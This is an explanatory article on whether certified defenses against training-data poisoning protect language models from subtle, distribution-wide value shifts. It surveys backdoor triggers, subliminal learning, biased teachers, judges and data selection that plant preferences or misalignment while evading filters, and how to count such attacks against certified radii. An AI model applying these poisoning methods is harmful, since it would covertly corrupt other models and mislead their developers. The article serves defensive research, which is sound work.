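# Do provable defenses against training data poisoning cover subtle, distribution-wide value shifts?

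## Background: poisoning, guarantees and value shifts

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters, adds, removes or selects training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Most defenses look for suspicious data or behavior, and their developers test them on known attacks. A smaller group, the provable defenses, guarantee mathematically that the trained model will change little, or not at all, as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit. That limit is usually a number of corrupted examples, which fits attacks that insert a few harmful ones. It is much less clear how well such a guarantee protects against an attacker who shifts the model's general preferences by slightly slanting most or all of the examples, each of which looks harmless.

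Poisoning is a current concern for companies that train on other people's data. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Fine-tuning, and where the poison gets in

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means that they go on training it with a smaller, chosen dataset until it answers as an assistant should. In supervised fine-tuning each example is a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the given responses become more probable. In symbols, it minimizes the average over all $N$ examples

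$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. According to *WildTrace* (2026), developers typically compute this loss over the response tokens alone. Whoever writes the responses therefore decides what the model imitates.

A second stage often follows, in which each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. An older method first trains a separate reward model on these examples, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly.

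Responses and rankings come from paid annotators, open collections on the web and, increasingly, other models. A model that writes or scores the training data is called the teacher, and the model trained on that data is the student. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models, describes a stronger teacher that guides the supervised stage and a reward model that ranks pairs of responses in the next stage.

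An attacker can poison training data through any of its suppliers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organizations rely on crowdsourced and community data that they find hard to vet. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack on preference data in which a malicious annotator reverses the labels and does not need to write anything. The training procedure averages over all examples without distinguishing honest ones from poisoned ones.

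A dataset's general slant can shift a model's stances with no attacker involved. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular public datasets and tracked the stances in their answers. After one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, it hardly moved toward neutrality, and its probability of taking a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Later preference training on a standard dataset changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. Preference training could also shift the model's stances when the researchers built the data with a deliberate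 gap in values.

### Three things an attacker may want

The oldest aim of data poisoning is to make a model give wrong answers on chosen inputs. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to label every site from one domain as real. Such an attacker needs to change particular outputs and would prefer to leave all others unchanged.

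Another attacker plants a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches on a hidden behavior. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the attack. In early attacks on language models, the trigger could be as crude as the letters "cf" (*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though they were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

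The third aim is a value shift, a change in a model's preferences, sentiments or loyalties that shows up on average across many ordinary prompts. It needs no trigger and no particular wrong answer. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a chosen entity, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short responses to Alpaca's general-purpose prompts. They then removed every response that a keyword list or a judging model flagged as referring to the entity. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. In one example, the prompt asks for an explanation of an API and the response is "A software intermediary." Student models trained on this data still came to favor the entity. A distribution-wide attack is poisoning of this kind, which puts a weak signal in most or all of the examples.

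Research on guarantees developed around attacks with other aims. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) sort attacks into untargeted ones, which lower overall accuracy, targeted ones, which force outputs on selected inputs, and backdoors, which need a trigger. A value shift most resembles an untargeted attack because both show up in averages. But a model's owner will probably notice a fall in accuracy, whereas a model that comes to favor a particular country can remain accurate on tasks such as converting temperatures.

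### Measuring a value shift

The usual test of a model's preference is to ask for its favorite many times, in slightly different words, and count the answers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) asked a small GPT-4.1 model for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings. The model named the owl 12% of the time at first, and more than 60% of the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 number sequences generated by a teacher model that favored owls. This is an instance of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data unrelated to it in meaning. Typical wordings, quoted from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), are "What's your top animal pick?" and "Which single animal speaks to your soul?"

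Draganov and colleagues ask models 50 variants of "Name your favourite ___". They count closely related answers too, such as "Christianity" when the target is Catholicism. They also ask for the model's *least* favorite, because a model that just mentions Reagan more often would name him there too. Models trained on clean data scored near zero. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers after training on the pro-Reagan set with a random tenth removed.

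Favorites are a narrow measure of a model's values, and there are others. For each of 11 topics, Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value as its average probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral across 50 questions, with five sampled answers per question. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses a measure that requires no generated answers. It is the share of test sentences in which the model assigns a higher probability to the wording that favors the attacker's side than to the same wording with the two rivals' names swapped.

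These are all averages, so a single answer proves almost nothing, since an untouched model also says "owl" about one time in eight. Small shifts are also hard to distinguish from noise. If a tester asks each of 50 questions once and the true rate is 12%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a drift of five points could easily be chance. This gives an attacker who is satisfied with a small drift across millions of conversations an advantage over a tester with 50 questions.

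### What a provable defense proves

A provable defense has three parts. The threat model states what the attacker may change and by how much. The property is what must stay true of the trained model. The proof has to cover every attack that the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. Write $D$ for the dataset, $M(D)$ for the model that training produces from it, and $T(D)$ for the set of all datasets the attacker could turn it into. A certificate for a property $P$ is then a proof that

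$$P(M(D')) \text{ holds for every } D' \in T(D).$$

Sosnin and colleagues treat this as a search for the allowed dataset that does the most harm. If that dataset leaves the property intact, so do all the others. The certified radius is the largest number of changed examples, or the largest size of change, for which the proof works.

A defense that has only survived testing gives much weaker assurance. Koh and colleagues tested five filters that remove outlying training points, and none of the earlier attacks they tried got past them. They then designed new attacks to evade the same filters. One technique was to place poisoned points close together, so that they looked normal to a filter that searches for isolated points. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

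The same three researchers had already tried to escape this cycle in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). They argued that stopping known attacks doesn't show that a defense will stop the next one, because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless. In their setup, an attacker who knows the clean data and the defender's method adds a fixed fraction of poisoned points, and the defender removes outliers and trains on the rest. They then bounded the damage over every choice of poisoned points. For a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, they bounded the error at 7% even with 30% poison added. That figure relied on statistical approximations and on a filter that knew the true center of each class, which no real defender knows. When the filter had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, the 7% bound no longer applied, and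 an attack with the same 30% drove the error to 40%.

A sound certification method never certifies something false, but it may be incomplete, meaning that it fails to certify some models that are safe. A small certified radius therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists. The defender also has only the dataset as received, which may already be poisoned, and no clean copy to compare it with. If the attacker changed at most $r$ examples, the clean dataset lies within $r$ changes of the received one, so a certificate that allows for $r$ changes to the received data also covers the clean version. But if the attacker changed every example, the clean version may lie far outside any radius the defender can compute.

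The certified property matters as much as the limit. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties for language models. Stability means that no token of a response changes. Validity means that the response cannot become one from a specified harmful set. Both concern the response to a given prompt, while a value shift is a change in an average over many prompts. Certificates for individual prompts can still be combined to bound that change. If 45 of 50 favorite-animal answers are certified against the same attacker, the number naming a particular animal can change by at most five, or ten percentage points.

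### Limits on number and limits on size

Threat models restrict the attacker in two basic ways. A limit on number lets the attacker change up to $n$ examples in any way. A limit on size restricts how far an example can move from its original under some measure of distance, so that $\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon$.

The bounded threat model of Sosnin and colleagues limits both how many examples the attacker may alter, at most $n$, and how much each may change, at most $\epsilon$. Setting $n$ to the size of the whole dataset lets the attacker change every example slightly, which in theory describes the distribution-wide attacker. Whether this helps in practice depends on how large an $\epsilon$ the proof can cover, and on finding a sensible measure of distance between two pieces of text, which is much harder than measuring the distance between two images.

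### A running case with two attackers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 prompt-response pairs, about the size of Alpaca. Two attackers take an interest in it.

| | Replacing attacker | Biasing attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples changed | 250 | 50,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.5% | 100% |
| Change to each example | anything at all | slight, and harmless to look at |
| Aim | a hidden trigger | a value shift |

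The replacing attacker is based on work by Souly and colleagues. Their figure of 250 comes from training models from scratch, so it isn't a known threshold for this dataset, but the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in their fine-tuning experiments. The biasing attacker is based on work by Draganov and colleagues and poisons the data by controlling the teacher that writes the responses. This attack depends on the share of poisoned examples. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Adding clean data therefore hinders the biasing attacker but barely affects the replacing one.

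Neither rule always holds. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples had almost no effect alone but planted a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. Results like this are a reason to want guarantees that do not depend on predicting an attack's strength.

To judge whether a guarantee covers either attacker, the company has to work through these steps:

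1. Describe the attack. Which examples can the attacker reach, how far can each one change, and what behavior, measured on which prompts, would count as harm?
2. Count what changes, in the unit that the guarantee uses. The same attack may touch 50,000 examples and only one supplier.
3. Compute the guarantee for this dataset and this training procedure, and compare its certified radius with the count or the size of the change. Check also that the certified property is one that a value shift would break.
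4. If the attack lies outside the threat model, treat the guarantee as silent about it and examine the data and the trained model directly. That is harder for the biasing attacker's work, because, as Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, observe, tracing a behavior back to its training data becomes much more difficult when the signal is subtle and spread across the whole set.

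## How a weak signal spread over many examples changes a model

The biasing attacker in the running case relies on being able to turn a model toward a cause with 50,000 responses that never mention it. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from experiments on subliminal learning, where the training data is unrelated to the trait the model picks up.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) first described the effect, and *Nature* published the full study in April 2026. Each experiment starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers turn one copy into a teacher by fine-tuning it or by giving it a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In one experiment, they use the prompt to tell the model that it loves owls. The teacher then produces lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384", and a filter discards every list that departs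 from a strict format. The researchers fine-tune the other copy on the remaining lists and then ask it about animals.

Training on number lists alone does not explain the jump in owl answers to more than 60% described earlier. A student whose teacher had no favorite gave owl answers only 12% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

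Students also picked up preferences for particular trees, and computer code could carry a trait just as numbers could. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that had been trained to be misaligned gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with written reasoning about math problems, even though the researchers kept only correct and harmless-looking examples. Neither the researchers nor the models they used as classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data.

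A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both share a starting model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano shifted students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The numbers seem more likely to carry small quirks of one particular model than a hidden message about owls that any model could decode, since Qwen should have picked up such a message too.

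### Why a student moves toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and a teacher share the same initial parameters, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared start by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that says how the model's output responds to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that tries to close this gap, measured as squared error, changes its parameters by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

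$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \,\lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never has a negative overlap with the teacher's change. The step's size and direction depend on the input, and the step is zero if the teacher's change makes no difference to the output for that input. Because the same parameters produce both number lists and opinions about animals, a step toward the teacher on numbers can also move the student toward the teacher's opinion of owls. If the two models start from different parameters, $J$ is different for each and the argument no longer holds.

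The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands, and it gives no minimum for how far the student moves. It also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, where the teacher and student have identical parameters and differ only in their prompt. The effect did appear in a very different kind of model, a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits from a teacher, although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

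### The arithmetic of accumulation

A signal that is very hard to detect in any single example can be obvious in the average over many. Suppose each response is scored on how far it leans in one known direction, such as toward what an owl-lover would write. Clean responses have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker shifts each response's score by 0.05 standard deviations.

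The best way to guess whether a single response comes from the clean or the poisoned set is to call it poisoned when its score exceeds 0.025, the midpoint between the two sets' means. This guess is right about 51% of the time. But the mean of 10,000 responses has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the same shift of 0.05 is 5 standard errors. In general, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in each of $n$ independent examples moves their mean by $\delta\sqrt{n}$ standard errors.

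| Responses averaged | Shift, in standard errors | Accuracy of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 250 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 50,000 | 11.2 | practically 100% |

Fine-tuning does this averaging automatically. The loss is a mean over all examples, so their effects on the parameters are averaged too. Random differences between responses largely cancel, while a lean they all share remains.

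Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, tested whether noise of this kind explains why published demonstrations need tens of thousands of examples. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its internal activations, then trained the student to find its own vector, so they could directly measure how closely the two matched. Some students learned from the tokens the teacher wrote, and others from the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token, which removes the randomness of sampling. Students given full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while those given only written tokens fell well short of that even after tens of thousands.

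A few hundred examples therefore already contain the trait, and the rest mostly average out the noise. Chen and colleagues model the push on the student as $F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \xi$, where $F$ is a matrix that measures how strongly each direction affects the number lists and $\xi$ is the sampling noise, whose variance is proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ training tokens. The student is slow to learn directions that have little effect on the numbers. Long training eventually recovers them, but it also amplifies their noise. Averaging out that noise requires new samples, which can be new answers to the old prompts, rather than more passes over the same data. A company that buys written responses trains on sampled tokens, so the attacker needs a large number of them, and a teacher that writes all 50,000 responses can supply enough.

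### Weak correlations in ordinary data

So far the signal has come from a teacher that wrote the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that ordinary datasets already contain weak correlations with almost any trait, so nobody needs to write new data to carry the signal.

Their account starts from a regularity in language models. Take a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$. The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response is approximately a product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt-response pair:

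$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle.$$

This is what "log-linear" means. The approximation improves steadily as the vectors get longer, and about 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure. In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, paper co-author Shetty (2026) adds that the regularity is absent from a freshly initialized model and develops early in pretraining.

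A trait then becomes a direction. Let $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\emptyset)$ be the difference between a model told to love owls and the same model with no system prompt. Every training example has some component along $v_s$. For an example about tax forms this is tiny, and it may be positive or negative. What matters for training is the sum,

$$\Big\langle v_s, \sum_{i} \psi(p_i, r_i) \Big\rangle = \sum_{i} \langle v_s, \psi(p_i, r_i) \rangle,$$

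and a sum of many small positive terms can be large. A student trained on such examples drifts toward the behavior of a model that has received the instruction, although it never sees the instruction. Number lists from an owl-loving teacher fit the same description, since the teacher tends to write what the instruction makes more probable.

Syla and Li (2026) list the assumptions behind this account in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on Shetty's lecture. Fine-tuning must mainly change the model's default position $\phi(\emptyset)$ and leave the example vectors $\psi$ roughly unchanged. The example vectors must also be roughly the same in different models, in which case data chosen with one model should work on another.

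The researchers tested this prediction on Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference data for training helpful assistants. They used one model, OLMo2-7B, to choose a subset for each target trait, removed the examples directly related to the trait, and trained other models on the remaining examples, unaltered. When the target was fondness for an animal, one trained model's answer about personal budgeting used the phrase "the elephant in the bushes" for large unexpected bills. Models trained on another subset, which contained only English, answered in a different language. A third subset made models more likely to answer like a power-hungry ruler. The effects carried over to other model families. A later study, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), used subsets of the same collection to move several student models toward flattery or misalignment, with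 a random subset as the control.

A different base model therefore protects the company with 50,000 examples less than the owl experiments suggest. The number lists did not transfer the owl preference from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen, so example vectors cannot be fully universal, but for ordinary preference text they are similar enough across models for a preference to transfer. An attacker who only selects data also leaves every example as its honest writer wrote it.

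The large number of dimensions also favors the attacker. The calculation of 5 standard errors assumed that the tester knew which direction to check. Suppose the tester knows only that the mean may have moved somewhere in a space of 10,000 dimensions, with equal noise in each. With 10,000 examples, the chance error is 0.01 in each dimension, and the combined error has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, twenty times the attacker's shift of 0.05. Training follows the sum in whatever direction it points, so it doesn't depend on knowing the direction in advance.

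### One bit per pair

Preference data gives an attacker an even narrower channel. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the biased model only judges responses written by another model. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a second copy of the same model, told to love cats, lions or pandas, judged them. The researchers used the judge's internal probabilities to identify the lists it favored most and least, then trained the student on these pairs as preferred and rejected responses.

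The researchers describe the channel as one bit per pair, although the judge's choice of a best and a worst list out of five carries about 4.3 bits. But they also trained a "swapped" model by direct preference optimization on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The two models' training differed only in which response in each pair was labeled better, so the gap between them measures the effect of one bit per pair.

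Each model was then asked, in 50 different wordings, to pick its favorite animal from a list of five. The effect sizes below are the gap between the normal and the swapped model, on a scale built from the answer probabilities. The win rate is the share of wordings in which the normal model gave the target animal a higher probability than the swapped model did. It should be around 50% if there is no effect.

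| | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size, supervised fine-tuning on one side of each pair | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| Effect size, direct preference optimization | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| Win rate, direct preference optimization | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Win rate, when a prompted judge answers in words | 0% | 12% | 34% |

The labels clearly shifted preferences for cats and lions, but hardly at all for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues report a larger overall effect for cats and lions from the labels than from data written by a biased teacher. But their totals for the labels add the normal model's rise to the swapped model's fall, and the teacher experiment has no swapped model. If we count only the rise over a control, the labels had a much larger effect than the teacher's data for lions (9.51 against 1.40), a slightly smaller one for cats (5.47 against 6.52) and a far smaller one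 for pandas (0.29 against 4.64). They also report that the signal can strengthen over repeated rounds of training. It did with supervised fine-tuning, but it weakened for all three animals with direct preference optimization.

The last row of the table matters most in practice, because a typical AI judge states its verdict in words. When the judge did that, the effect disappeared or reversed. A win rate of 0% for cats means that the *swapped* model showed the stronger preference for cats in every wording. This reversal may be chance. The study calculates its error margins as if the 50 wordings were independent, but they are near copies put to the same two models, so one accidental difference between the two training runs could tilt them all. A judge that already had the trait from fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas, but still failed for cats. The study therefore shows that labels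 can carry a trait when someone can read the judge's probabilities, but leaves open how well an ordinary written verdict would work.

### Disputes over the mechanism

Researchers agree that subliminal learning happens but disagree about how. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* describes one early explanation, token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens. Telling Qwen 2.5 7B that it loves the number 23 raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favorite animal from 1% to 90%. A cat-loving teacher might therefore overuse certain numbers, and a student that learns to write those numbers would come to like cats.

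Entanglement cannot be the whole explanation, because the trait still passed when Schrodi and colleagues removed entangled tokens (cited in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*). Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different favorites would write different numbers. Blank and colleagues add that if training had merely made the word "cat" more likely, a student trained by a cat-loving teacher might also name the cat as its *least* favorite animal, but it never does.

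Their explanation is the steering vector, a direction that someone can add to a model's internal activations to push its behavior toward a trait. In their experiments, the system prompt acted on the teacher much like such a vector, and fine-tuning gave the student a similar one. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to their original values, more than half of the trait disappeared. They also tested 16 animals and found, as the explanation predicts, that the ones that could steer the model directly were mostly the ones that students learned to love. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed at both. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) further supports the explanation, since teachers with a trained vector passed on their biases more strongly than prompted teachers in all four models tested.

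The steering account could also explain why traits seldom transfer between models. A vector has effects related to its meaning, which filters remove from the data, and side effects specific to one model, which remain in the numbers. Blank and colleagues do not claim that this account explains the whole effect, because part of it survived when they removed the vector.

Another dispute is over whether the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter on top of them. The adapter's rank determines how many independent directions of change it can learn. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect rises with rank and then falls. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64, and neither transferred under full fine-tuning, which trains all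 the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimizers, which scale the step for each parameter separately.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right ...*, attributes much of this to the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, low ranks picked up the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks needed more data, and full fine-tuning needed hundreds of thousands of examples, with results still improving toward a million. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones, as one would expect from the noise model of Chen and colleagues. With selected preference pairs, the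 trend reversed and higher ranks learned the trait better, which the reply does not explain.

So "artifact" is too strong a word, though the training method does change how much data the attacker needs. By these figures, 50,000 number lists could shift a model trained with a small adapter but would probably fail to shift one trained with full fine-tuning. But the biasing attacker writes ordinary text, which leaves more room for a signal than number lists do. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, normal-looking answers to open-ended prompts gave three models from different families a preference for a chosen leader, place or religion. This was not strictly subliminal, because the answers kept faint associations with the target.

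### How fragile the effects are

Small changes in the setup can remove the effect. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen, with its default system prompt in place, on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves. The best adapter named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. When training used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, wolves appeared in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in about 1% under Qwen's own. The system prompt works almost like a trigger, so this sensitivity gives little protection to a company that trains and deploys its model with the same prompt, as many do.

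Transfer also depends on the trait and the data. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that a preference for sequoias passed to GPT-4.1 nano through numbers but not through code. In the paper's experiment with five small models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, two could teach and learn a taste for entertainment topics, and the others mostly could not. Sharing starting weights gave no clear advantage, although the theorem might suggest it would, but the experiment covered only one trait in one small architecture. Selection bias is another concern in the paper, since researchers may be tempted to report only the traits that passed. Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answer to "What is your favorite tree?", so a fair test needs several traits and a clean control.

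Attacks can also instill the wrong trait. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, data written to favor Stalin sometimes produced a model that loved Lenin. An attacker who wants a specific result would have to test the attack first, ideally on the model the company will use and with similar settings. Fragility makes some attacks fail, but the company cannot tell in advance which ones, because nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given dataset will pass on.

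Measurement may also explain some apparent failures. In one run described in the LessWrong reply, the model almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand training steps, and then the rate rose sharply. The probability it gave to "cat" had been rising smoothly all along, but the sampling method ignored unlikely words, so a tester who only counted answers would have missed the growing preference.

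## Count what the attacker controls

A company can use a certificate only if it can express the attack in the certificate's unit. For most provable defenses, that unit is the number of training examples that differ between the dataset the company received and the one honest suppliers would have sent. This number is easy to count when an attacker slips in a few bad examples, but when the attacker wrote the whole dataset, it is hard to say which honest dataset to compare it with.

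### The distance between two datasets

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean dataset $D$ and the poisoned one $D'$, which is the collection of examples that appear in one but not in the other:

$$d(D, D') = |D \setminus D'| + |D' \setminus D|.$$

Each example the attacker adds or removes counts as one change. Altering an example, even just flipping its label, counts as two, because it removes the original and adds a new version.

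An altered example counts twice because of how their defense assigns examples to models. The defense splits the training set into disjoint parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A hash, a number computed from an example's contents, determines its shard. Inserting an example therefore affects one shard, but altering an example can move it from one shard to another, which can spoil two votes.

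Other threat models keep the dataset's size fixed and count each replaced example once. Levine and Feizi use this count in their second defense, which covers attackers who change only labels. Its hash ignores the label, so a relabeled example stays in its shard.

Mixing up the two units can double the apparent protection. A certified radius of 300 in symmetric difference covers 250 inserted examples but not 250 replaced ones, which amount to a distance of 500. It is not always clear from a study's wording which unit it uses. Ghitu and Wicker define their limit by symmetric difference but also describe it as the number of training points an adversary must change, and these differ when the adversary edits existing points.

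A defense also needs a rule for counting duplicates. If it treats the training data as a plain set, 250 copies of one example count as one, which is safe only if training also discards the copies. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) treats the training set as a multiset, so every copy counts.

The distance counts changed examples, regardless of how much each one changed or why. One altered word counts as much as a complete rewrite. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that voting defenses protect against attacks with and without triggers. A value shift therefore falls outside the guarantee only if it changes too many examples.

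### Four routes into the running case

An attacker who replaces 250 of the company's 50,000 examples with poisoned ones creates a distance of 500, while one who adds 250 poisoned examples to 49,750 honest ones creates a distance of 250.

A biased teacher writes all 50,000 responses. Each example consists of a prompt and its response, so an example with a changed response counts twice even if the prompt is untouched. The total is at most 100,000, and slightly less if some responses, such as temperature conversions, are the same as an honest teacher's.

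A supplier can also poison the data by choosing which genuine examples to keep. Studies vary widely in how selective they are. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) scores 50,000 genuine examples for their lean toward a behavior and keeps 150. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) keeps anywhere from the top 5% of the pairs that lean toward the target (in a large collection) to all of them (in a small one). Suppose the company's supplier picks its 50,000 examples, unaltered, from a pool of 500,000. If the clean dataset is the whole pool, the attacker has made 450,000 deletions. If it is a random draw of 50,000, the two selections share about 5,000 examples by chance, so the distance is about 90,000.

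A biased judge who labels 50,000 preference pairs changes only the labels that an honest judge would have assigned differently. If that is one pair in ten, the distance from the honest dataset is 10,000 in symmetric difference and 5,000 in a model that counts each flipped label once. But a judge may also choose which responses form each pair. In the experiments of Magistrali and colleagues, the judge picked the best and worst of five responses, which can change nearly every pair.

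| Route | Symmetric difference | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned examples added | 250 | does not apply |
| 250 poisoned examples swapped in | 500 | 250 |
| Biased teacher writes every response | up to 100,000 | up to 50,000 |
| Biased selection from 500,000, against a random draw | about 90,000 | about 45,000 |
| Biased judge flips one label in ten | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Reinforcement learning does not fit in this table, because it has no fixed dataset to count. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favorite animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, kind of list and animal pair, the student's preference still moved measurably toward the judge's animal, compared with a run under a judge that favored another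 animal. The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative probability of the two animals' names, and in several combinations they did not show up in sampled answers. Counting what the attacker controls is difficult here because each score changes the student, which then writes different lists. After the first update, an honest judge and a biased one are no longer scoring the same examples.

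### The missing clean dataset

Every certificate in this family compares the model with one trained on a clean dataset that the company has never seen. For the 250 added examples, that comparison is still well defined, because the clean dataset is whatever remains without them, even if nobody knows which ones they are. When a biased teacher wrote all the data, removing its examples leaves no clean dataset for the comparison.

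The obvious substitute, the dataset that an honest teacher would have written for the same prompts, is not unique, because a language model samples its responses at random. The same honest teacher, run twice, will word its responses differently for most prompts that need more than a few words. Two clean datasets can therefore be almost 100,000 apart, about as far as the poisoned dataset is from either. A large distance between two datasets also doesn't mean that they have different effects. The attack of Draganov and colleagues still worked after another model paraphrased every example, which probably moved the dataset close to the maximum distance from the original poisoned version.

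That maximum also limits what any certificate can guarantee. Two datasets of 50,000 examples are at most 100,000 apart, so a certificate with that radius would have to hold for every dataset of that size, including one in which every response praises Reagan. A model could meet that standard only if its certified behavior did not depend on its training data.

There is a more generous way to count, which looks for an honest dataset close to the poisoned one. For a given prompt, let $P$ and $Q$ be the honest and the biased teacher's probabilities over all possible responses. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. A standard result says that an honest and a biased response can be drawn together so that they are identical except with probability $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. This distance is tied to how well anyone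 could tell the two teachers apart. If the best possible test identifies the source of a single response with accuracy $a$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = 2a - 1.$$

In the earlier example, where each response's score shifted by 0.05 standard deviations, the best test was right 51% of the time, so the total variation distance is about 2%. The 50,000 biased responses are therefore statistically equivalent to 50,000 honest ones with about 1,000 replaced. The distance a certificate must cover falls from 100,000 to about 2,000, so a certificate with a somewhat larger radius would cover the attack.

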